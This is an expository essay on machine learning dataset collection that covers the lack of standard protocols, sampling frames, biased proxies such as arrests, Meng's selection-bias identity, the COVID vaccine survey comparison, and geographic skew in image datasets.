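# The lack of standard data collection protocols in machine learning and the bias that enters at collection

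## What a collection protocol is and why machine learning has no common one

In machine learning, engineers build software by fitting a program, called the model, to examples instead of writing out its rules. The examples form a dataset, which might contain labeled photographs, sentences with their translations or rows of hospital records. A *collection protocol* is a written plan, fixed in advance, of what data to gather, from where, with which instruments, by whom and under which rules of inclusion. Survey researchers and clinical investigators routinely work from one. Machine learning has no generally accepted protocol, so each team settles these matters for itself, and outsiders often cannot find out how. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes many existing datasets as poorly documented, with little record of how they were created.

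### Population, frame and error

The *target population* of a dataset is all the people, objects or situations its makers want it to represent. The *sampling frame* is the list, website, archive or other pool they can actually draw from. If a team wants pictures of human faces and takes them from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, its target population is humanity and its sampling frame is the photos uploaded to the site. This frame excludes everyone who doesn't appear in those photos, before the team makes any further choices.

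*Collection bias* is a systematic error in a dataset that comes from how people gathered the data. Gathering more data in the same way does not remove it. It is *selection bias* if some members of the target population are more likely than others to be included, and *instrument bias* if the cause is the device, its settings or how someone uses it. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) takes its distinction between systematic and random error from a catalogue of 109 biases in research. Systematic errors lower the validity of an estimate, random errors lower its precision, and a larger sample improves only precision.

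A small calculation makes the difference plain. Suppose that half of a target population are women, and that a woman has a 4 per cent chance of ending up in the dataset and a man a 6 per cent chance. Women will then make up about 40 per cent of the dataset. With 100 people in it, chance typically moves that share by about 5 percentage points either way; with a million, by about a twentieth of a point. The extra 999,900 people have bought a very precise estimate of the wrong number. In general, if π is a member's chance of inclusion and *y* the quantity of interest, the average of *y* in a large dataset misses the population average by

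cov(π, *y*) / mean(π)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example this comes to −0.005 / 0.05, or −10 percentage points. The size of the sample does not appear in the expression. The error vanishes if everybody has the same chance of inclusion, and also if the chances differ in a way that has no connection with *y*: too many left-handed people in a dataset of voices will probably do no harm.

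In public debate and much of the research literature, "bias" means unjustified disadvantage to a social group rather than systematic error. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski criticise machine learning research for concentrating on this meaning and neglecting the causes of systematic error. The two meanings overlap, but each covers cases the other does not. A thermometer that reads half a degree high for every patient produces a systematic error but disadvantages no group. An accurate list of past presidents contains few women, and a model that learns from it what a president looks like may repeat an old injustice even though the data contain no collection error. Researchers call this historical bias. Under the 2023 survey's definition, a real and correctly measured difference between populations is not bias, however unfair it may be. The survey therefore rejects the term "desirable bias",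 which some medical researchers use for sex differences that a doctor should take into account.

That definition depends heavily on the target population. The list of presidents is an accurate record of who has held the office, but a badly skewed sample of who could hold it. If nobody has written down what a dataset is for, there is no stated population to measure its error against.

A team comparing litter in two countries by an ordinary survey would set its protocol in advance. It would define the population (every public street), the frame (a list of street segments from the mapping agency) and the draw (say, 500 random segments in each country). It would also choose one camera, set the hours for using it, define what counts as an item of litter, and tell the surveyors what to do when a street is closed. A clinical study's protocol similarly specifies who is eligible, which hospitals take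 part and how staff take measurements.

To gather a large number of images, Open Litter Map, which Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe as the most comprehensive set of litter images, relied on anonymous volunteers to take and label the pictures. The website and app were at first available only in English, so most users were in the United Kingdom and some were in the United States, without anyone having to choose that population. A reader who treated the map as a representative sample would conclude that Britain has more litter than India, when British users had merely uploaded more photographs.

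### Three claims about the missing standard

In the same survey's chapter on data collection, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski argue that machine learning has no standardised guideline for collecting data, which makes uniformity hard to ensure. They write that bias often enters at the first step, when people design the collection, and that some commonly used datasets meet the requirements of top conferences and journals but may still be biased because of how people gathered them. They recommend a standardised protocol as the remedy.

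They cite no study for any of these sentences. The cases that follow, including the litter map, show that bias can arise at collection, but not how often it does or whether a common protocol would have prevented it. A common protocol would not necessarily have removed the litter map's skew. If the protocol had required every project to accept photographs from volunteers through an English-language app, every project that followed it would have had the same skew.

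### What the makers of datasets report

The evidence on whether teams follow any common guideline comes mostly from interviews. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people across the industry. Most interviewees said their teams had no process for collecting balanced or representative data. A software engineer called the team's practice "almost like the wild west". A data scientist said no real thought went into whether to take data in: "If it is available to us, we ingest it."

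In these interviews, the "wild west" remark came from one engineer describing one team, but Jo and Gebru (2019) write in *Lessons from Archives* that researchers use the phrase for dataset creation in general. However, Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had already drawn press coverage for unfairness, and they suspect that their interviewees were unusually motivated to do better. If such teams had no process, less motivated ones probably had none either.

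In the questionnaire, 73 per cent of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem reported collecting more training data, the most common remedy. More data corrects a systematic error only if it comes from somewhere the old data did not. One engineer working on the automatic scoring of school essays needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were very rare in what the collection team delivered. The engineer had no good way to tell the collectors which schools to go to. The choice of schools is a question about the sampling frame, and with a protocol the team would have had to consider it before collecting any essays.

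*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when such questions go unasked. It reports a larger set of interviews, with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa who were building systems for medicine, farming, lending, conservation and other fields where mistakes hurt people. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem in the data causes worsening problems downstream. Ninety-two per cent of the participants had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two to three years to surface. In an Indian conservation project, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers then learned that their data was missing most poaching attacks.

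The 92 per cent figure is based on participants' own accounts of cascades, which can also start with a camera shifted by the wind or with missing documentation, so it does not measure the rate of collection bias. The more relevant finding here is that 74 per cent of participants had to collect data from scratch, and many of them admitted they were unprepared for it.

Later interview studies show little sign that practice has converged. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 creators of some of the most cited datasets, including Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of a large part of the web. They found that creators improvise when aims such as size and balance conflict, because no standard practice exists for resolving the conflict. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*,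 interviewed ten practitioners in one organisation who prioritised data quality but had no shared definition of it and often judged it by ad hoc inspection. European Union law now requires representative training data for high-risk systems. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, asked 14 practitioners in the EU how they meet such requirements. They found that teams tended to react to audits and that the division of responsibility between engineers and lawyers was unclear.

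Machine learning has several guidelines for data collection, but none that the field in general accepts or follows. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 curators who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. Even these curators knew little of the existing guidance, and one could not recall ever coming across explicit guidelines for fair collection. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) had already proposed a standard questionnaire about each dataset and asked creators to read through the questions before collecting anything. Much of the other advice had appeared outside the main machine learning conferences.

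Most of these studies recruited through personal contacts and referrals, which introduces selection bias, so they cannot be used to estimate a percentage for the field. Coverage of private companies is especially thin because their employees were generally reluctant to speak to Orr and Crawford about in-house datasets. Still, accounts from different continents, industries and years agree that there is no shared procedure.

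### Why no common protocol formed

Much machine learning data is older than the project that uses it. Many practitioners interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues worked with data gathered for another purpose, such as migration surveys, and found that it lacked the variables their models needed. A clean-energy team in the United States trained a model on satellite images of the Northeast and could not transfer it to the team's own site, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. Language researchers also rely on existing text. Jo and Gebru reviewed the paper titles from one 2019 computational linguistics conference and found at least seven on Twitter, another five on "social media" text and nine on online news. For years the standard dataset for training programs to label parts of speech came from the *Wall Street Journal*. A team that reuses such material can still choose its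 source and filters carefully, but it cannot plan the original collection.

Machine learning also lacks a common protocol because its data serves many different uses. A pollster wants each group to appear in proportion to its numbers. The practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), who came mainly from the car industry, judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which the system must behave safely. A near-collision may happen once in a million kilometres and still warrant thousands of examples. These sampling rules are opposites, and each is right for its purpose. The study therefore treats quality as a judgement about a particular use, which has to be made again when a dataset is put to a different one. Categories also change meaning from place to place. One of the curators who spoke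 to Zhao and colleagues pointed out that race in a South Asian country does not work as it does in America, and another thought a gold standard for fairness more or less impossible.

This is the best argument against a common protocol, and it does show that no single set of answers would suit every project. But projects could still answer a common set of questions, as clinical trials do. A heart trial and a vaccine trial recruit different patients and measure different things, but both have to state beforehand whom they will recruit and what they will measure.

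Few teams write down even their own answers, largely because data work earns little credit. "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", a practitioner in Indian healthcare told Sambasivan and colleagues. Models brought publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. University courses used small, clean datasets, and participants in their study had learned almost nothing about designing a collection or instructing the people who label the data. One of the curators in the study by Zhao and colleagues called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) analysed the papers that introduce computer vision datasets and concluded that dataset creators valued efficiency over care, universality over context, and work on models over work on data.

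Speed and size also help explain why machine learning has no common protocol. The dataset creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed worked against conference deadlines and funding limits, and some feared that a rival was assembling the same dataset. The makers of IKEA Assembly, a set of recordings of people putting furniture together, had wanted equal numbers of men and women. Time and money ran short, they did not want to discard recordings they already had, and men remained over-represented. A protocol with a quota would have required the team to address the imbalance while they could still correct it, though they might not have had the time or money to do so. C4, a large collection of web text, came from a group of nine, and one member said that "none of us was the dataset person".

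Several dataset creators also treated size as a substitute for selection, reasoning that enough good data outweighs the bad. This is true of random faults, such as blurry pictures, but not of a biased sampling frame, because the error in the formula does not depend on the number of items. Size also makes the bias harder to find, and one of C4's creators conceded that at some point a dataset becomes too large to audit.

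When people don't have time to check a dataset for bias, they may rely on the fact that it has been published. A creator of TweetEval, a benchmark built from existing collections of tweets, told Orr and Crawford that most of the component datasets had already been published, so "we didn't even check for these kinds of biases". This is only one remark, but it shows how a biased dataset can remain accepted, because each new user assumes that an earlier one checked it.

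### The comparison with archives

Other fields have collected records of human life for far longer than machine learning has. Jo and Gebru compared machine learning with archives and found mostly institutional differences. An archive starts from a mission statement that names the subjects or groups whose records it will collect, whereas a machine learning team tends to start from whatever data is available. Archives employ full-time curators who weigh the risks and benefits of acquiring material. Several people supervise each decision and keep a record of what the archive added or removed. The profession has codes of conduct, a framework for enforcing them, and standard forms of documentation.

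Jo and Gebru place methods of data collection on a scale from "laissez-faire" to "interventionist". Indiscriminate crawling of the web, for instance for pictures of faces, is at the laissez-faire end. Community archives, in which a group has a say in how others see its culture, are further along. Curated archives with a narrow remit, such as the Hoover collections on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century, are at the interventionist end. Jo and Gebru don't claim that one point on the scale is best for everything, but they argue that data collected with too little intervention will repeat the biases of its source, and that intervention has to begin before statistical reweighting. Reweighting can give more importance to the few members of a group who are in the data, but it can't make up for people who are missing from it.

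The parallel with archives is limited because archives exist to preserve memory, while many machine learning datasets exist to raise a score on a defined task. An archivist can also read a letter before accepting it, but a web crawl is too large for anyone to read. *Lessons from Archives* proposes that institutions share the cost of archival methods through consortia, and that data collection become a full-time profession. A form that teams fill in themselves would be much cheaper, but it would leave out the people with the authority to refuse material.

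Professional standards did not keep archives free of bias either. Traditional archives concentrated on the papers of governments and social elites, and began to record other lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. For generations, trained curators had shared a view of whose papers were worth keeping. A mission statement at least puts such a view in writing, so critics can find and dispute it.

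### One name, several datasets

The lack of uniformity is easiest to see in tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet. Researchers compare models for such data on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of datasets, and the comparison is valid only if everyone uses the same datasets. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand. They repeatedly found different contents under the same name and source. Some versions lacked certain features, the columns from which a model predicts. Others reduced a task with many possible answers to a yes-or-no question. Some even had a different target, the column that the model has to predict. Comparisons between benchmarks on a given dataset were therefore often invalid, because two research groups could report scores on "the same" data after solving different problems.

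Erickson and colleagues partly blame OpenML, a public repository from which many of the benchmarks took their data. A higher version number there means only that someone uploaded another file under the same name. Users who assumed that a higher version was an improvement picked up variants that someone had prepared for one particular study.

Erickson and colleagues kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets. They wanted real prediction tasks of small to medium size in which a random split of the rows is appropriate. The other 1,002 are not all defective, since datasets were also dropped for not fitting these criteria, including image data stored as tables and many variants of artificially generated data. The inconsistencies also arose when datasets were reused, after collection was over, so they show a loss of uniformity but not whether the original collectors drew a fair sample. Erickson and colleagues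 always looked for the raw version of a dataset for their own benchmark and changed as little in it as possible. This restores a common file but keeps any errors the first collectors made.

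## Deciding what the dataset should represent

Before a team that collects its own data looks for a source, it has to name the target population and the *construct*, the abstract quality the dataset should capture, such as toxicity, diversity or medical need. No instrument records a construct directly, so the team records something observable in its place, which researchers call a *proxy*. For example, a hospital looking for the patients with the greatest medical need may only have records of what each patient's care cost.

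The dataset can then fail its purpose in two ways. The sampling frame may leave out part of the target population, and the proxy may differ from the construct even for people inside the frame. These errors need separate checks, because even a perfect random sample of patients would still contain data on spending rather than need. A proxy can also differ from the construct in text datasets. Several teams that wanted examples of offensive language searched for slurs and swear words. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* that such a search misses abuse that contains none of the listed words. The search also ignores context, although the same word for a group can be harmless or insulting depending on who writes it.

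### Arrests in place of crimes

American judges often consult a statistical risk score when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. The construct is the risk that the defendant will commit another crime, and the proxy in the score's underlying data is whether police arrested earlier defendants again. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite predicting crime from arrest records as an example of sampling bias, because the records cover only offenders whom police caught.

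Researchers who check such scores have tended to use arrests for violent crime as a proxy for offending, because police have less discretion there than with drugs or traffic. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this proxy in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using violent incidents that police agencies in 16 US states had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each Black or White. Within Tennessee, 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in Nashville. If arrests serve as the label, an assailant in Nashville looks about twice as dangerous as one in Memphis who behaves identically. Arrest rates also varied by crime. Across the states, police made an arrest in about 73 per cent of murders but only 29 per cent of rapes, so a score built on arrests will badly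 underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

The direction of the racial bias is hard to predict. For drug and traffic offences, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. In the violent incidents, however, police arrested 56 per cent of the White offenders and 42 per cent of the Black ones. Most of that gap comes from differences between places. Memphis, for example, has a low arrest rate and 89 per cent of its assault offenders were Black, but within the city police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. No single adjustment for race would therefore make arrests an accurate measure of offences. The comparison itself also uses a proxy for offences, because it counts only the incidents that police knew of and reported. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that some agencies may have left out incidents that ended without an arrest, which would exaggerate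 the differences between places.

Recording more about each person does not necessarily help. Many researchers favour using all the available data, on the ground that a model can ignore whatever is not useful. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows why this can fail when a model is trained to predict a proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood in the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

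They also prove a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the variables already in the model and Z a candidate for inclusion. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out does at least as well on the true outcome whenever

cov(Y, Z | X) and cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

that is, whenever Z rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome among people who are alike in X, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra information generally does help, so the trouble again comes from systematic error.

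A team can calculate the second covariance from its data, but it has to make an assumption about the first, which involves an outcome it has not recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county but had to simulate the offending, because nobody had observed it. Sometimes a team can measure the construct another way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that, for the same amount of speeding, police issued more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others. A team would learn more about its proxy from even a small study of this kind, planned before the main collection, than from more tickets.

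### What a small selection bias costs

The other departure, between the sampling frame and the target population, has an exact formula. The one in the previous section used each member's chance of inclusion. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, works instead with who actually ended up in the data, so the result holds for any dataset, whether or not anyone drew it at random. Let *f* be the share of the population in the dataset, let R be 1 for every member who is in it and 0 for everyone else, and let *y* be the quantity of interest. Then

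sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between R and *y* across the population, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is positive if members with high values of *y* are more likely to be in the dataset and zero if inclusion has no linear relationship with *y*. The second factor depends only on the share of the population sampled. It is zero for a complete census and grows as the share shrinks. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of *y* in the population. It measures how much members differ in *y*, so if they all had the same value, a sample of one would be enough.

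The error equals the covariance of R and *y* divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation of R and *y* multiplied by their standard deviations. Because R is 1 for a share *f* of the population and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle factor.

Now take a population of 1,000,000, a sample of 10,000 and a yes-or-no trait that half the population has. The share *f* is 0.01, so the middle factor is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5. Suppose the correlation is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as nothing. The error is

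0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. The sample puts the trait at 52.5 per cent. The usual margin of error for 10,000 people is one point either way, so the team would report with confidence a range that excludes the truth.

To produce this error, 1.05 per cent of the people with the trait have to end up in the sample and 0.95 per cent of those without it. Few teams would notice such a difference in willingness to take part. Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the number of random draws that would have the same typical error. For a large population it is approximately

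(*f* / (1 − *f*)) × (1 / ρ²)

which here comes to (1/99) × 40,000, or about 404. The other 9,600 people have added almost nothing to the accuracy of the estimate.

The middle factor shrinks as the sample grows, so a larger sample would reduce the error if the correlation stayed the same. But suppose the team collects data on 100,000 people in the same way, so that 10.5 per cent of those with the trait and 9.5 per cent of those without it join. The correlation rises to about 0.017, the error is still 2.5 points, and the sample is still only about as accurate as 400 random draws. A larger sample does not remove selection bias unless it approaches the entire population, and even then it may help surprisingly little. With a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, some 115 million people, would be no more accurate than 400 random draws.

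Larger populations also make the error harder to suspect, because the standard error calculated as if the sample were random understates it by more. In the worked example, the error is five times that standard error. The multiple is roughly ρ√N, where N is the population size. Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, a sample of 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would again be about as accurate as a random sample of 400, but its error would be about 76 standard errors.

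The data defect correlation cannot be calculated from the dataset alone, because everybody in it has R = 1. Estimating it requires comparing the dataset with an outside figure, such as an election result or a census count, and a protocol could name that figure in advance. The identity also assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it does not account for the error a bad proxy introduces. It applies only to averages, and a trained model estimates much more than an average, but the model's accuracy on a test set is an average, with *y* equal to 1 for each item it gets right. If the photographs that are easiest to collect are also the easiest to classify, the reported accuracy will be too high, and a bigger test set from the same source will not correct it.

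### Three surveys of the same population

Outside figures good enough for this check are rare, but one exists for COVID-19 vaccination. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses while adults were reporting in several surveys whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC count. All three had American adults as their target population and collected answers online, but they differed in sampling frame and size.

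| Survey | Responses | Sampling frame | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | households on the Census Bureau's address list with a known mobile number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | a standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points |

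The Facebook survey was the largest and the least accurate. In April 2021 it collected a quarter of a million responses a week, but its estimate of the national vaccination rate was less accurate than one from a random sample of ten people would have been. The official count was subject to delays, but even if it was wrong by 5 per cent, the survey's error in May would still have been between 14 and 20 percentage points.

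Survey organisations expect some imbalance in their samples and correct for it by reweighting the answers. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education or race. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39 per cent of the population but 21 per cent of its weighted sample, and these adults were less likely to be vaccinated. This explains part of the error but not all of it, because the Household Pulse did weight by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Political allegiance and rural residence may account for some of the rest, but neither of the large surveys recorded which party people supported.

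Bradley and colleagues then reweighted one March wave of the small survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The new estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the small survey's advantage had therefore come from recruitment. Ipsos had supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. These 21 people made up only 1 per cent of the wave, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point. Small surveys were not always accurate, though. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys in the study also missed the official figure.

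Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, disputed the verdict of an early version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They replied that they had built the survey to spot local outbreaks and follow trends, which requires many answers from every region every day. A steady bias does little harm to such comparisons. They argued that Meng's identity measures only how well a dataset estimates a population average, and that a random sample of 20 people, which the early version had treated as equivalent to the survey, could not rank 50 states at all. In their simulation, matching the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March, when the states barely differed, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

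They have a good case on the ranking of states, and the published study itself found that the survey's ranking agreed much better with the official one in May than in March. Their case is weaker on trends, because the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The survey group had also published its own national vaccination estimates, despite advising that such figures be treated with caution. Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that the survey overestimated vaccination. The remaining dispute is mostly about what the data was for, since the same 250,000 answers were useful for ranking states but nearly worthless for estimating the national vaccination rate.

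### Datasets that claim to be diverse

Makers of machine learning datasets often call them "diverse", a term less clearly defined than vaccination. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues studied what the word meant in practice. They searched the abstracts of papers from the main conferences on computer vision, language, machine learning and fairness, up to September 2022, for mentions of diversity or bias. They kept the papers that introduced a dataset or new labels, removed irrelevant ones by hand and randomly selected 135 image and text datasets.

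Three authors coded the papers. They first coded the same three papers independently, compared their answers and refined their codebook's definitions. They then divided the other 132 among themselves, so most papers had only one coder. A paper counted as having a concrete definition of diversity if it stated one explicitly, used it consistently and listed which aspects of the data were diverse. A paper that called its dataset diverse in several different senses did not qualify.

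Only 52.9 per cent of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. The paper marks whether each dataset had a concrete definition but gives no total. In AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024), Andrews says that the term was "rarely clearly defined or measured in a consistent manner". "Rarely" overstates the lack of definitions, since the paper's tables list one for many datasets, including Cityscapes, a well-known set of street scenes. The inconsistency is clearer, as diversity meant different things in different datasets. In 58 it meant variety in what the items contained, such as objects, poses or vocabulary. In 26 it meant variety of sources, in 18 variety of topics, in 16 variety among the people shown or described, and in two variety among the people who did the labeling. Even when diversity meant the same thing, it was measured differently. MOTSynth, a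 set of artificial street videos, and JHU-Crowd, a set of crowd photographs, were both presented as having diverse weather, but one used nine weather categories and the other three.

The JHU-Crowd paper also said that its large number of images "results in increased diversity", but more images from the same sampling frame would leave the same gaps. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues found that the papers for 48.5 per cent of the datasets offered a model's performance as evidence. This can mislead too, because a model may score well by relying on a *shortcut* in the new data, a cue that predicts the label there but not in the setting where people will use the model.

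Their remedy comes from measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with turning abstract qualities into numbers. They recommend that collectors first define the quality they want to measure, called the construct, then choose observable indicators for it, with their scales and inclusion rules, and finally test the result. To test reliability, a team can repeat the collection, for instance by rerunning the same web queries later, and check whether the data is equally varied. To test validity, it can train a model on the new dataset and test it on an existing one with the same labels, or compare the two datasets on a published diversity score. Good agreement is only moderately reassuring, because two datasets drawn from the same part of the web may share a bias.

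They illustrate the method with Segment Anything, Meta's set of 11 million photographs for training programs to outline objects. Its makers claimed geographic diversity and specified two indicators of it, the country of each photograph and that country's income level. But a program guessed the country from place names in the captions, and "Georgia" may mean a country or an American state. Counting by country also hides differences within each one. The makers did not publish the instructions given to the photographers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the variety of objects came from deliberate sampling or just from the number of pictures.

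Researchers have not yet settled how best to measure diversity. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025), a paper on natural language processing, discusses which dimensions to measure, how to measure them and how to judge the measures, but does not claim definitive answers. Collectors can write down what "diverse" means in a particular dataset without waiting for those answers.

### Data without a single purpose

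Many teams will say they have no target population to name. A large body of web text may help to train a system that tutors children, drafts contracts and answers medical questions in many countries. Each use has its own population, and the collectors can't foresee them all. Meng's account of data quality supports this position up to a point, since a dataset has a different data defect correlation for every quantity estimated from it, and its bias can therefore be defined only for a particular quantity.

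Zhao, Andrews and colleagues argue that no dataset can be diverse in every way, so collectors should choose the variables that matter most for the intended task and explain what they left out. Their example is iNat2021, a dataset of wildlife photographs. Its makers included only species that "enough" people had observed "enough" times within a year, and admitted that the threshold was arbitrary. A user who wants to identify rare orchids therefore knows to look elsewhere. The makers of a general-purpose dataset can do the same for several uses, naming for each the population, the construct and the outside figure that would reveal an error in the data. They will not foresee every use, but someone with a new one can see that nobody has checked the data for it.

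Unforeseen uses are another reason to sample at random wherever possible. Random sampling keeps the correlation between selection and every variable close to zero, including variables nobody has thought of yet, whereas a team balancing its data by hand covers only the variables on its list. But a random sample represents only the frame it comes from. The Facebook survey invited a random sample of active Facebook users every day, but it could not reach adults who were not on Facebook, and the people it invited could decline to answer.

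## Choosing sources and filtering what comes in

Most machine learning teams take data that other people have already put online, rather than sending out photographers or interviewers, and then discard much of it. The source determines the sampling frame. Filtering then makes some items in that frame more likely to be kept than others, so it can bias a dataset even if the team chose its source well.

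### What the usual sources over-represent

The data a volunteer project collects depends on who volunteers. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski report that Open Litter Map's English-only launch drew mostly British users. Suppose a British town has fifty active users, and an Indian town with ten times as much litter has one. If every user photographs the same proportion of the litter in their town, the map will show five times as much litter in the British town. A translated app would have brought in users from more countries, but the counts would still have depended on how many people joined in each one. To compare places, the organisers would also have needed to record volunteers' effort, such as which streets each person walked, including the clean ones.

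Having many volunteers does not make them representative. More than a million people have contributed to OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit, and *Exploring Urban Form Through Openstreetmap Data* (2020) cites a 2013 estimate that over 95 per cent of contributors were men. This imbalance is more likely to bias optional entries, such as which shops or playgrounds contributors choose to add, than the layout of streets, which is the same whoever draws it.

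People on photo-sharing sites choose what to photograph as well as whether to take part. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, point out that people upload pictures that are exciting or likely to attract attention, and have little reason to post mundane ones. They noticed that the stoves in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs taken largely from the web, look less used than the stoves in people's homes. A model for a kitchen robot would need pictures of stoves that look used.

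Search engine results also depend on the query. Most public image datasets began with a list of English nouns, which their makers entered into a search engine or a site such as Flickr. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tried the same searches on Flickr in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures, for instance of weddings. An English query misses photographs that people have tagged only in another language, and some clothes, festivals and household items have no English name. Search engines may also use image classifiers to decide what a picture shows. If so, pictures that existing classifiers fail to recognise are less likely to appear in the results and enter the next dataset.

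In a web crawl, a program follows links and copies the pages it reaches. This seems to involve less choice, but the program can copy only what somebody has published. Collectors who want images with descriptions are limited further, to images that came with a caption or with alt-text, the description a website provides for people who cannot see the image.

### Where the photographs come from

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google measured the resulting skew in two popular datasets. They used web addresses and accompanying text to try to find the country of origin of every image in Open Images, which has about 9 million, and in the 14-million-image version of ImageNet. They succeeded for about 2 million images in Open Images and a smaller proportion of ImageNet. The United States supplied about 32 per cent of the located images in Open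 Images and about 45 per cent of those in ImageNet. China supplied about 1 per cent of the located images in each dataset and India about 2 per cent, though they were then the two most populous countries.

These percentages are rough because the pictures with known locations may differ from the rest, but only an enormous error would bring India's share near its share of the world's population. To see whether the skew affected models, the team asked workers in Hyderabad to find pictures from their own communities on the web. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labeled the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. Shankar and colleagues attributed the problems to other people adopting the datasets for different uses, and did not blame the makers, who had built them for particular research purposes.

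DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial cloud services and one research model on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items that a team of photographers had taken in 264 homes in 54 countries, with a record of each household's income. Each system proposed labels for the photographs, and human annotators judged whether any of a system's first five labels was right. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was at least 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

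The choice of training data probably explains only part of that gap. Dollar Street sometimes labels an item by its purpose, so pots used to keep food cool appear under "refrigerators". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which adds a second set of labels to Dollar Street, gives the example of a straw mat filed under "bed". A system that correctly identified the straw mat could still be marked wrong. The annotators who judged the answers were also all based in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues thought this made little difference.

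Researchers can avoid the web's skew by paying people for new photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, divided roughly evenly among six regions of the world. Through the company Appen, they paid more than 4,500 workers to photograph objects around them with a phone app. The instructions required new pictures, good light, and an object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Workers therefore could not pick their most attractive old photos, and everyday objects such as dustbins were photographed whether or not anyone would have found them interesting enough to post.

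CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, recognised 85.8 per cent of the European photographs but 78.7 per cent of the African ones. A model trained on part of ImageNet had a similar gap. The differences were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95 per cent of the stoves from Central and South America and 67 per cent of those from East Asia. The team had deliberately picked objects that were likely to look different around the world, so a random selection would probably show smaller gaps.

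Commissioned pictures also come from a sampling frame, in this case the people who work for Appen. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose three or four main countries in each region, partly based on where the company had workers, so most of the African pictures come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The wording of a request also affects which pictures people send. The team received too few pictures of stoves until it explained that the word covered any cooking surface, whether electric, gas or induction.

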